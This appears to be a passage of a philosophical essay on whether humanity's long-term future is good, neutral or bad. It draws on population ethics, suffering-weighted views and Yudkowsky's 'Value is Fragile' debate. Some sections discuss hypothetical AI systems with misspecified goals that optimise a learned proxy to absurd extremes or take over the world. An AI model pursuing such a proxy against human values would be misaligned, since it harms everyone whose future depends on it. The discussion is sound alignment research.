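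A spacefaring civilisation might treat animals better than we do. Factory farming could end as meat substitutes get cheaper and people care more about animals. But a forecaster in 1921 who expected growing compassion to reduce the suffering humans cause would have missed the rise of factory farming. On Earth, people have also reduced wild animal populations by taking their habitat, which is good if most wild lives are bad. Settling space could reverse that. Even a one-in-a-million chance of stocking a million planets with wildlife would add, in expectation, another Earth's worth of wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolating from the present leaves it unclear whether the future's value is positive or negative.

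### What powerful agents would want

Their main argument is more abstract and does not depend on today's mix of species. It has four steps.

1. Future agents will have tools powerful enough to shape the world as they like.
2. Some of their preferences will be about others, meaning that they will care how the world goes even where it makes no difference to them.
3. Those preferences could match what we would want after long reflection, could concern things we are indifferent to, or could be the exact opposite of ours. Exact opposition is unlikely, because it is only a tiny part of the range of possible preferences.
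4. Future agents will therefore spend more on creating what we would value than on creating what we would deplore, and deliberate effort produces far more value or disvalue than side effects do.

One objection to the second step is that evolutionary competition might eliminate everyone who spends resources on others. Paul Christiano, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, replies that competition favours patience rather than selfishness, since a patient altruist can gather resources first and do good with them later. Brian Tomasik finds this plausible in theory but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

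For the third step, imagine that on reflection we would want some kind of being to be free. Future agents might well not care about these beings, but they are much less likely to actively want them to be unfree. Reflection helps too, because future agents should have more time, knowledge and intelligence for thinking about morality than we do.

The fourth step rests on efficiency. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of our experiences are peak ones. An agent who wanted to create happiness could design minds for that purpose and get far more of it from the same energy. In what they call a wild guess, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims that match our reflective values as to aims that oppose them. They accept that most resources may go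 to things we would not care about either way. But they claim that the good futures contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, so the expected value can be positive even if good futures are uncommon.

A made-up example shows how much depends on side effects. Suppose that agents spend 1 per cent of their resources on creating happiness, a fortieth as much on creating suffering, and the rest on aims unrelated to anyone's welfare. Total welfare is positive if each unit of the remaining resources causes, on balance, less than about 1 per cent as much suffering as a unit spent on happiness creates happiness. This condition is easily met if a unit of resources produces thousands of times more happiness by design than suffering by accident, but it is not met if some common kind of work is best done by minds that suffer.

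### Objections to the optimistic case

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) argues that Brauner and Grosse-Holz leave out many relevant considerations. The essay lists six arguments that the future's expected value is positive, six that it is negative, and eleven that could go either way. Ten of the first twelve form opposing pairs.

| Topic | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
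|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease and poverty have declined | Humans have a terrible record of harming each other and animals |
| Intentions | People want good more than bad, and technology helps them get what they want | People also want power, status and revenge, often at others' expense |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism and care for later generations | Selection spreads genes, often at the expense of the animal's welfare |
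| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to protect themselves | Many may be small, strange minds with no power |
| Relations between groups | Cooperation benefits everyone involved | Threatening to cause suffering can pay |

Anthis scored the arguments and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often the methods of combining scores gave each result, not how probable good and bad futures are. The scores are subjective and many of the arguments overlap, as Anthis warns, so the tally is weak evidence and the individual objections matter more.

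Indifference is probably the most serious problem. People built factory farms because they wanted cheap meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. Future agents might create digital minds to do their work, take part in experiments or entertain them. Those minds might be able to feel and could vastly outnumber the agents who made them, but people may find it even harder to sympathise with software than with a pig.

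Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that designed minds need not inherit the strong pain that evolution gave animals. A fatal injury can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many, so animals may have evolved to feel pain more intensely than pleasure. They also think that most suffering could be removed from working minds without losing much productivity, in which case even slight concern for those minds would prevent much of it. But most people say they care about farm animals, and factory farming continues anyway, which counts against this reply. The reply would be more convincing if removing the suffering cost almost nothing.

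Conflict between agents is another danger. A rival could extort resources from anyone who cares about suffering by threatening to create and torture millions of simulated people. Anthis notes that agents could deter such threats by committing never to give in, and that a threat may work without anyone carrying it out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a civilisation able to avoid extinction and settle space must be fairly good at coordinating. But avoiding extinction only requires enough coordination to prevent the worst disasters. Rational parties can still fight if each has private information about its own strength or cannot trust the other to keep a deal.

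Good things may also be harder to make than bad ones. Many people think that a valuable life needs a combination of things, such as knowledge, love, freedom and pleasure, and that a life with only one of them is not worth much. Intense pain, however, seems very bad by itself. If so, a future that falls short of the ideal could easily contain a lot that is bad and little that is good. This objection is much weaker if simple pleasure can make up for simple pain, as hedonists think, and stronger if a universe full of mindless pleasure would be nearly worthless.

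Our descendants could decide not to settle space if they found that it would do harm, which seems a good reason to keep humanity going until they know more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option adds only a little value, because the agents most likely to use it well are also the least likely to cause a terrible future. They illustrate this with invented numbers.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
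|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

If the four cases are equally likely, the expected value is −3.75. Good agents who learned that the suffering-focused view was right would stay at home, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the expected value to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent agents would go anyway. Anthis adds that there is no way to shut down a civilisation spread across many stars, so later generations might not be able to reverse the decision to spread.

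These objections weaken the optimistic case but don't refute it. Deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale seems much less likely than deliberate kindness. It is much harder to say whether kindness would outweigh the harmful side effects of everything else, and nobody has a good estimate of how common or intense those side effects would be.

### One future under different moral views

Even if we knew exactly what the future held, we might disagree about whether it was good. A future might hold 10 billion excellent lives at a welfare level of 50, a trillion pleasant but very short lives at 1, and 5 billion terrible lives at −50. The table compares this future with extinction, leaving aside the interests of people alive today. Totals are in billions.

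| View | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 × 50 + 1,000 × 1 − 5 × 50 | 1,250 |
| Critical level of 2 | 10 × 48 − 1,000 × 1 − 5 × 52 | −780 |
| Bad lives count ten times as much | 10 × 50 + 1,000 × 1 − 10 × 5 × 50 | −1,000 |
| Procreation asymmetry | No single total | Neither better nor worse than extinction |

On the critical-level view, the trillion short lives count against this future because each falls slightly below the bar. Something like this might happen. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which most work is done by copies of human minds that exist for a few minutes or hours to do one task. Mogensen notes that this economy could be good on the total view but would be a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view. Most wild animals probably fall below the bar as well, even if their lives are worth living. Some philosophers would lower the bar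 for simpler animals. But then a large enough number of barely contented ants would be better than any population of flourishing humans, which is the kind of result the critical level was meant to avoid.

More strangely, average utilitarianism could imply that adding a future full of lives not worth living would be an improvement. On this view, a population's value depends on its average welfare, counting every being that has ever lived. If the wild animals of the past had bad lives on average, adding people whose lives are slightly less bad would raise the average.

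### Is it good to create happy people?

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. In this debate they usually take the form of the procreation asymmetry, the claim that adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good one makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to make extinction desirable, because some future lives are bound to be miserable and the happy ones apparently do not offset them.

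Mogensen argues that this conclusion does not follow. Consider three possible populations, with a dash where someone never exists.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 5 | – | – |
| Population 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Population 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Population 2 adds two good lives to population 1, so according to the asymmetry it is no worse. Population 3 has the same people as population 2 and is plausibly better, because Cal gains four units and Ben loses only two. If population 1 were better than population 3, it would also be better than population 2, which the asymmetry rules out. So population 1 is not better than population 3, even though population 3 contains a bad life. Adding happy people can apparently cancel out something bad, despite being neutral in itself.

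The asymmetry can also cancel out something good. Suppose that Ann's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and the change also brings Ben into existence at 1. It would be better for both of them to be at 5, because welfare would be equal and the total higher. But the asymmetry implies that having both at 5 is no better than having Ann alone at 5. Ann's gain therefore does not make the world better overall. Applied to the far future, the asymmetry gives no clear reason to want extinction, but it also makes it hard to argue that survival would be better. The philosopher John Broome finds this cancelling effect so odd that he rejects the idea that adding good lives is neutral.

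David Benatar claims that coming into existence is always a harm. For someone who never exists, he says, the absence of pain is good but the absence of pleasure is not bad. On this view, a life with any pain has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and its pleasures give it no advantage. He concludes that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

Replying to Benatar, Mogensen compares two lives, each with two periods. The first is mildly pleasant in both periods (1, 1), and the second is wonderful and then slightly painful (5, −1). Benatar accepts that the first life, which contains no pain, is no worse than never existing. Most people would say that the second life is better than the first. If so, the second is also no worse than never existing, which contradicts Benatar's claim. To avoid this, he would need to deny that a little pain can ever be worth accepting for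 much greater happiness at another time in one's own life.

### Giving suffering more weight

A common alternative is to count both happiness and suffering but give suffering more weight. The example below has three possible futures. One unit of happiness cancels out one unit of suffering if the two have equal weight.

| Future | Probability | Happiness | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 per cent | 100 | 4 |
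| Neutral | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| Terrible | 10 per cent | 0 | 100 |

Expected happiness is 0.4 × 100 = 40, and expected suffering is 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.6. If w is the weight on suffering, the expected value is

40 − 11.6 × w

With equal weights, the net value is 28.4, so the future is well worth having. If suffering counts ten times as much, it is −76. The net value becomes negative when w, the weight on suffering, exceeds about 3.4.

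When suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the expected value would become positive if the chance of the terrible future fell below 2.4 per cent and the neutral future became correspondingly more likely. That would not be enough if the good future contained as many as 10 units of suffering for every 100 of happiness, because the good future would then be worth nothing.

The weight also affects what is worth working on. With equal weights, moving one percentage point of probability from terrible to neutral is worth 1 unit, about the same as moving one from neutral to good (0.96). At a weight of ten, the first change is worth 10 and the second 0.6. On a view that caps the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering, a large future would count as bad even more easily.

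The extra weight given to suffering might reflect a moral judgement or a fact about minds. Anthis gives happiness and suffering equal moral weight but observes that when people imagine the most intense pleasure and pain, the pain tends to seem greater. If that is only a result of how animals evolved, the difference could shrink or disappear in designed minds. A moral judgement that relieving suffering takes priority would still apply, whatever kinds of minds existed.

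The main moral argument for extra weight starts from a problem with the total view. On that view, for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out a harsher version, in which the larger population also includes people in pure agony. However many of them there are, the total view implies that enough barely good lives would make this population better than one where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers.

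Counting suffering ten times as much does not solve this, because ten times as many barely good lives would produce the same result. Solving it by giving suffering more weight requires holding that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. But on that view, a safe, mediocre world is better than a near-perfect one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single extreme pain. Among 10^38 lives, some extreme suffering is almost certain, so anyone who held this view would have to reject nearly any large future, however good the other lives were.

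Our intuitions about these cases may be unreliable in both directions. We probably underrate 10^38 happy lives because nobody can picture that many. But evolution would favour creatures who believed that life was worth its pains, whether or not it was, so we may also overrate how good life is.

Mogensen describes a version of the total view that leans the other way. It ranks higher goods, such as autonomy and creativity, above any amount of simple pleasure or pain. On this view, the best human lives could outweigh any number of lives that were only slightly worse than nothing, perhaps including those of intensively farmed chickens. The view gives much less reason to think they could outweigh lives of real agony.

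Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might still want humanity to survive, because the universe could already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. In a rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that we would have a 20 per cent chance of finding such suffering, and that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources on relieving it. They guess that the ratio of altruistic to harmful spending would be 40 to 1, in which case future agents would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately created. At 10 to 1, they would create about twice as much as they relieved, and the break-even ratio is about 21 to 1. The estimate also assumes that all other spending has no net effect on suffering, which is the hardest assumption to defend.

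### Reasons that do not depend on adding happy lives

We may have reasons to want a future that don't depend on how many happy people it contains. Perfectionists value great achievements in fields like art and science. Parfit thought this favoured survival, because the greatest achievements might be yet to come. Mogensen is more doubtful. If what matters is the average level of achievement, a long and comfortable decline could make history worse as a whole. The first proof of a theorem is also worth more than the thousandth, and over trillions of years humanity might run out of important new things to achieve.

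Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual capacities for thought, feeling and morality, and that valuing something properly includes wanting it to last. This fits the feelings of many people, who want humanity to continue but have no wish to make the population as large as possible. On this view, humanity has a reason to live through the stelliferous era but not much reason to fill billions of galaxies. But the view depends on humanity being valuable on the whole. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. The same concern for preserving valuable things counts against a species that is driving many others to extinction.

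Unfinished projects are another reason. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone now alive will live a normal lifespan but no more children will be born. He argues that much of what we do would then seem pointless, including work like cancer research that may take generations to succeed. Our projects need people to continue them, though not a vast number. Each new generation would start projects of its own, so this reason could last as long as humanity does. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord makes the related argument that we owe it to past generations to carry on what they handed down to us.

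These reasons might be enough to favor humanity's survival if happiness and suffering were roughly equal, but they could not justify a future in which most lives were terrible. Past generations could hardly expect us to continue their work if that were the result. Mogensen thinks any plausible moral view must accept that extinction would be better if enough future lives were horrible.

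## Are most possible futures valueless?

A future can be worthless without being bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of the idea that value is easily lost, expects that a universe no longer guided by human values would be dull rather than cruel. Whether most possible futures are worthless depends on what "worthless" means. Even if most are, a worthless future may not be likely.

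### Empty, cancelled out or negligible

A future is empty if it contains nobody for whom things could go well or badly. It might contain only rock and gas, or factories that run for trillions of years without any conscious minds. On most views, an empty future has no value, though G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world is better than an ugly one even if nobody ever sees either.

A future could have zero net value because it contains large and equal amounts of good and bad. An exact balance would be a coincidence, so the realistic case is a future whose net value is very small compared with the amount of good or bad in it.

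A future is negligible if it achieves only a tiny share of the value of the best feasible future. Any cutoff is arbitrary, but a thousandth (0.001 on the value scale) is strict enough for most purposes.

| Future | Empty? | Cancels out? | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines fill the reachable universe | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 billion lives at a welfare of 50, and 10 billion at −50 | No | Yes, if happiness and suffering have equal weight | Yes, on the same condition |
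| An ideal society fills the Milky Way and goes no further | No | No | Yes on a linear view, no on a bounded view with a low ceiling |

Empty and cancelled-out futures are always negligible, because they score zero, but a negligible future can also be a wonderful place to live. For example, on a view without a ceiling on value, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia an illustrative score of 0.0001, which is well under the cutoff. Someone who says that most futures are valueless may mean that they will be lifeless, or only that they will be good to live in but score below the cutoff.

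A supercluster full of simulated people could be close to the best feasible future or completely empty, depending on whether those people are conscious.

The distinction also affects what people could do about a worthless future. Suppose the good in a future would score 0.3 by itself and the bad −0.3. Preventing a tenth of the bad would raise the total from 0 to 0.03, well above the cutoff. An empty universe has nothing bad to prevent, and usually no one who could improve it.

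### Counting futures and estimating odds

Almost every way of arranging matter is worthless. If the atoms of a city were scattered at random, the result would be dust. Forethought accepts this but doesn't think it follows that the future will probably be worthless. Almost no arrangement of steel, glass and rubber is a working car, yet we expect General Motors to build one. Its engineers know what a car is and want to make one, so they don't choose arrangements at random.

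Counting possible outcomes gives a probability only when each outcome is equally likely, as when drawing a card from a well-shuffled pack. Possible futures aren't equally likely, and the result also depends on what is counted. Almost no arrangements of atoms have any value, but many of the kinds of society people have lived in contained worthwhile lives.

A small example shows how much the odds depend on the process. Suppose that a valuable future needs ten features, such as conscious minds, variety and freedom from constant pain, and that a future lacking even one of them is worth nothing. If each feature is present or absent on the toss of a coin, the chance of getting all ten is

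(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

If people try to secure each of the ten features and succeed with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of securing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The possible futures are the same in both cases, and only one of the 1,024 combinations is any good.

| Chance of securing each feature | All 10 present | All 100 present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 per cent | less than one in 10^30 |
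| 0.95 | 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| 0.99 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 0.995 | 95 per cent | 61 per cent |

The alarming figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on treating the features as independent, but a civilisation that cares enough to secure nine of them will probably care about the tenth. If each of ten features has a 5 per cent chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing can't exceed 10 × 5 = 50 per cent. So the chance of getting everything is between 50 and 95 per cent, however the features are related. If each feature instead has a 50 per cent chance of being missing, the range is 0 to 50 per cent.

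Listing more features doesn't by itself make a good future less likely. "Freedom" could be one feature or three: freedom of thought, of speech and of movement. If freedom has a 95 per cent chance, its three parts together also have a 95 per cent chance. Giving each part a separate 95 per cent chance and multiplying them would make a good future look less likely only because the same feature had been split into three.

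LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a "random" artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise human values because those values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest computer program that specifies them would be long. If that program took 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, there would be 2^8000 programs of the same length, or about 10^2408, and a designer who typed bits at random would almost certainly fail to write the right one. But the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that the AI is chosen at random. No designer works that way, and neither evolution, upbringing nor the training of a machine on human writing draws minds evenly from a list of programs.

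Counting does establish the weaker claim that if valuable arrangements are so rare, a valuable future won't come about by luck, and something has to steer towards it. General Motors, for example, builds cars because the people who work there want cars built. Yudkowsky has compared hoping for a good future without such steering to holding a lottery ticket, because the space of possibilities is big, the target is small and the aim is poor. The first two points are easy to grant, and most of the dispute is about the aim.

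### Good futures that hardly count

People who steered towards something good could still end up with a future of negligible value if the best use of resources were vastly better than the uses they settled for. Forethought calls this idea the Extremity of the Best and proposes a test for it. The test starts with all the ways a surviving civilisation might use resources, weighted by how likely each now seems. It then excludes uses that are worthless or harmful, along with the near-best uses, which are those at least 90 per cent as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. Efficiency here means the value produced per unit of resources. The Extremity of the Best is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average among the near-best uses. Because the test excludes worthless uses, it measures how far the other good uses fall short of the near-best ones,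 and the number of worthless uses can't support the claim.

Forethought begins with the evidence from pleasure. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, and if "a few" means five, each of those seconds was worth about 60 million ordinary ones. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may do the same. Both patterns could hold if each kind of pleasure levels off, but some at far higher levels than others.

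People's choices count against the Extremity of the Best. Suppose you could have either ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life so far, or three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by the rest of the ten years at a level no better than being unconscious. Three days is about a twelve-hundredth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option is in effect denying that the best possible experience is 1,200 times better than the best they have had. Forethought thinks the first option is either better or at least not clearly worse, but warns that this could be a failure of imagination, since human brains did not evolve for bliss. It is agnostic about the Extremity of the Best if hedonism is true, and finds the question even harder on other theories of wellbeing, where nobody knows how to tell, for example, whether the deepest possible appreciation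 of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. Those goals must also inherit what he calls metamorals, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2011) applied the same idea to AI design, and a longer version is titled *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. His main worry is a powerful machine with the wrong goals, but the claim covers any future, whoever or whatever controls it.

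The argument starts from the variety of things people value. Yudkowsky cites a textbook by the philosopher William Frankena that lists things people value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace and adventure. According to the online reference entry *complexity of value*, no one could write this list as a page of computer code, because most of its terms have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the rest. But settling the matter, according to the entry, requires a theory of what makes something valuable. A hedonist, for instance, would cut the list to one item.

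The same entry contrasts values with the pursuit of truth. Human brains evolved to solve hunter-gatherer problems, yet they can understand general relativity, because finding things out has a common core that carries over from one problem to another. According to *complexity of value*, morality has no such core. A machine that behaved well in three familiar kinds of situation could therefore go badly wrong in a fourth that depended on a part of human values the first three hadn't tested.

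Yudkowsky also claims that losing a single part of human values can ruin the whole future. His main example is boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with every human value except that one might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time, in every galaxy it could reach. A mind that cared about the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not about whether it had really discovered anything or helped a friend, would spend eternity deluded. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about consciousness might make a great many discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss would ruin the future, not that losing any value would.

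The longer paper discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices and then make them value it. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine, once powerful enough, might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, which would satisfy the goal it had learned without making anyone happy.

The last step in the argument is that nothing else would supply the missing value. Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored. A creature that never tried anything new would fail, but trying new things is useful only while there is something to learn. An efficient agent with a fixed goal would explore for a while, find the best option available and then stick to it. Humans want novelty even when it has no further use, which he sees as an accident of our evolution. He also expects no later correction, because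 a mind without this value would not want to acquire it, and if such minds ran everything, nobody would be left who missed it.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought it parochial to insist on human values and were happy for the future to develop with or without them. Yudkowsky is content for future beings to look nothing like us and to have pleasures we can't understand. But he suspects that people who welcome such a future are assuming it will contain conscious, curious creatures who enjoy their lives. Those are human preferences too, and minds that lack them won't create such a future.

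### What kind of worthlessness the argument needs

Yudkowsky's examples of worthless futures lack value for different reasons. A universe of discoveries without consciousness is empty, and so is one full of microscopic smiling faces. In the future where one experience repeats endlessly, someone is enjoying it and nothing bad is happening, so that future is neither empty nor cancelled out. It could be worthless only if its value is negligible, which depends on how much a repeat is worth.

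Let the best feasible future contain N different experiences, all equally good, and let the looping mind have one of them N times. If each repeat is worth a fraction r of the first occurrence, the loop's share of the best is

(1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

When N is enormous, this is almost exactly r. If repeats are worth nothing, the loop is worth one experience out of perhaps 10^38, and Yudkowsky is right. If a repeat keeps 1 per cent of its value, the loop scores 0.01, which is ten times the cutoff for a negligible future. A hedonist who adds up everyone's pleasure would set r at 1 and call the loop ideal. A mind that can repeat anything would choose the best experience it could find. If that experience were 100 times better than the average one in a varied future, the two futures would be equally valuable even with an r of 0.01.

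The boredom example shows that a universe without boredom could be almost worthless to someone who gives variety very great weight, but not that omitting one value leaves nothing good. The argument is strongest when nothing else would count without the missing item, and consciousness is the only obvious candidate.

### How large an error does it take?

Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim, that small errors of many kinds would destroy most value. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Carlsmith examines this claim and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if you start to mutate a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of what a machine makes from it "falls off rapidly". The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for the claim is extremal Goodhart, a variant of the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Two goals can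 agree closely across ordinary situations but may diverge when a powerful agent searches a much larger space for whatever scores highest on its own goal. If they do, the option it chooses would be no better by the other goal than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter would be worthless.

In a simple model, whether that happens depends on how the agent's errors are distributed. Let V be the true value of an option, measured from the average, and let the agent choose by a faulty score U = V + E, where E is the error. Suppose V and E are independent. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, options with a score of u have an average true value of u/2, so a higher score always means more true value on average. An agent that picks the top scorer from a million such options gets on average about 71 per cent of the true value of the best one, and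 it gets the same share if it searches a trillion. If instead most errors are small but a few are far larger than any difference in true value, the top scorer will almost always be an option with one of those huge errors, and its true value will be about average.

Extreme optimisation therefore ruins value only if the errors have a longer tail than the value does. Yudkowsky's examples are plausible cases of this, since a goal that leaves out consciousness could be fully met by a universe with nobody in it. But they don't show that errors are usually of that kind. Carlsmith notes that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down.

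*On the fragility of values* distinguishes adding to human values from leaving part of them out. Suppose H stands for human values in full and W for some unrelated aim that can vary by at most one unit, which is tiny compared with H. An agent that maximises H + W must end up within one unit of the best possible H. If it fell further short, it could raise the total by switching to the best world for H, since it would lose at most one unit of W. Leaving out the value of variety, however, is equivalent to adding an aim that exactly opposes variety, and if variety matters a lot, so does that aim. On this account, human values are fairly robust once someone has specified them fully, and the danger is that the specification omits something important.

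A reply to that essay points out that an omitted value may be satisfied anyway. Nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a lot of it. The reply adds that many things people seem to value in themselves, perhaps including autonomy, may only be useful for getting other things, in which case a goal that left them out would lose nothing. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing else could supply a missing value. But an agent creates a by-product only while its way of pursuing its goal happens to produce it, and it would switch if it found a more efficient way that didn't.

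Katja Grace, who researches the future of artificial intelligence, doubts that realistic errors would look like the ones Yudkowsky describes. In "But exactly how complex and fragile?" (2019), she compares forgetting to include consciousness with forgetting to mention nostrils when describing a face. A person might do that, but a system that learns from thousands of photographs hardly ever draws a face without a nose. She suspects that values learned from examples would have similarly mild errors, and that the result might be a utopia that fell short of the best one imaginable.

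The comparison leaves out the effect of maximising. A program that generates faces is built to produce typical ones. In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert adjusted images to make parts of a recognition network respond as strongly as possible. Without further constraints, this produced noise and meaningless fine patterns. They got recognisable images only by adding rules that kept the pictures close to natural ones. Learned values might likewise be reasonable in typical cases and absurd at the maximum. If so, the future's value would depend on how hard its rulers optimised as well as on what they wanted.

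Grace also questions how sudden and how permanent the mistake would be. If a machine took over the world in a day, any flaw in its goals would be permanent. If flawed systems gained influence slowly, people could notice the problems and adjust the systems. Laws, social pressure and campaigns already push back in this way against imperfectly aligned forces such as corporations and political parties. Grace doesn't claim that this guarantees a good result. Logic alone can't settle the outcome, because it would depend on whether people corrected the systems faster than the systems gained influence, and nobody has measured those relative speeds.

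Grace's utopia and Yudkowsky's warning may be compatible. The future she describes is not empty, but on a linear view with a very high standard for the best possible future, its value could still be negligible by comparison.

### Would changed descendants be worthless too?

When "Value is Fragile" appeared, Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values rather than some others. Yudkowsky answered that we call the path of evolution fortunate because we judge it by the values it gave us. That is consistent, but "almost nothing of worth" then means almost nothing of worth by human standards. Beings with quite different aims could still have lives that were good for them, and the total view would count those lives whether or not anyone like us approved of their aims. To conclude that the universe would be worthless, Yudkowsky also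 has to hold that such beings, whether aliens or artificial minds, would feel little or nothing good.

Hanson returned to the subject in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), published on the same day as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary, they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. They also argue that states with any value, such as joy, are such a tiny part of what minds could be like that no particular process is likely to produce them. Hanson objects that the same argument would apply to our biological descendants, since selection and culture will shape them too, in circumstances we can't foresee. If the argument worked, he says, they would also want strange things and feel no joy, and people today would have to stop all such change.

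People who defended the book to him said that machines would change faster than humans and that human desires are harder to bend. Hanson thinks that culture already changes human desires quickly and a long way, and sees no reason to care about speed by the clock. He singles out three assumptions for doubt:

- joy and happiness are very rare among possible minds;
- past training or selection tells us nothing about later behaviour;
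- all influence over future minds has to come early, after which nobody can respond to how they behave.

Readers of Hanson's essay argued about whether a mind's later desires are predictable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have foreseen that natural selection would produce a taste for ice cream or artificial sweetener. Falk Lieder replied that somebody could have, because evolution gave animals crude detectors for things like energy-rich food, and it is no surprise that a new product can set them off. Erich Grunewald answered that this explanation works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess, comedy or monasticism, all of which matter a great deal in human life. Lieder's theory may predict that minds will come to want new things without predicting which ones.

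Hanson's objection refutes the view that every change in values destroys value, but it is weaker against the claim that a few particular parts of our values have to survive. Three thousand years of cultural change have transformed people's religions, politics and manners, but children are still born with much the same capacity for pain, affection and boredom. How much this history should reassure us depends on how much of what matters lies in that shared inheritance. Descendants who redesigned their own brains could lose it. Yudkowsky's argument would then apply to them just as it does to machines, and he could accept that conclusion.

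Accepting it has a drawback. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, Hanson described efforts to fix the values of all future minds as "value totalitarianism". Parents teach values to their children, he wrote, but most people are revolted by the idea of brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can never question what they learned. Preventing anyone anywhere from creating descendants with unapproved values would also take a frightening degree of global control. He conceded that fixing values is one option for dealing with conflict between generations. A reply on the paper's behalf was that calling a computer virus our child doesn't give it a child's claims on us. That answers Hanson only if the new minds, like a virus, aren't conscious.

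### Other people's values

If slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, Carlsmith asks, how many humans have values close enough to one another's?

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated its best experience for ever, and some would accept a life of perfect illusion. Yudkowsky uses both futures as examples of ruin. If these friends would still hold their views after long reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are no better than his stock example, a paperclip maximiser, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Classical and negative utilitarians often have the same education and the same friends, but they would use unlimited power very differently. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might prefer the universe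 empty. Even two classical utilitarians could settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard the other's universe as a waste.

The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Nearly all moral systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people built them from such cases. We can infer little from this agreement about what each system would recommend when taken to its conclusion.

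One reply is that human beings would converge on the same values if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody in this debate has defended. It is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account of how machines go wrong. He argues that failed predictions correct an agent's false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects its goals. A mind that resolves its conflicting desires can therefore end up with any of a great many consistent sets of goals. Humans also have many conflicting desires, so if only consistency constrains moral reflection, people could come to hold different values in the same way. Even apart from this, many human desires are for oneself or one's own family, and two perfect egoists want different futures by definition.

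Taken to its conclusion, this line of thought implies that I could trust only my present self to run the universe, because other people's values differ from mine and my own might change a little when I read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given complete control, would create a future much better than one full of paperclips. He draws out the conclusion to show that nothing in the abstract argument keeps it from ruling out almost everyone.

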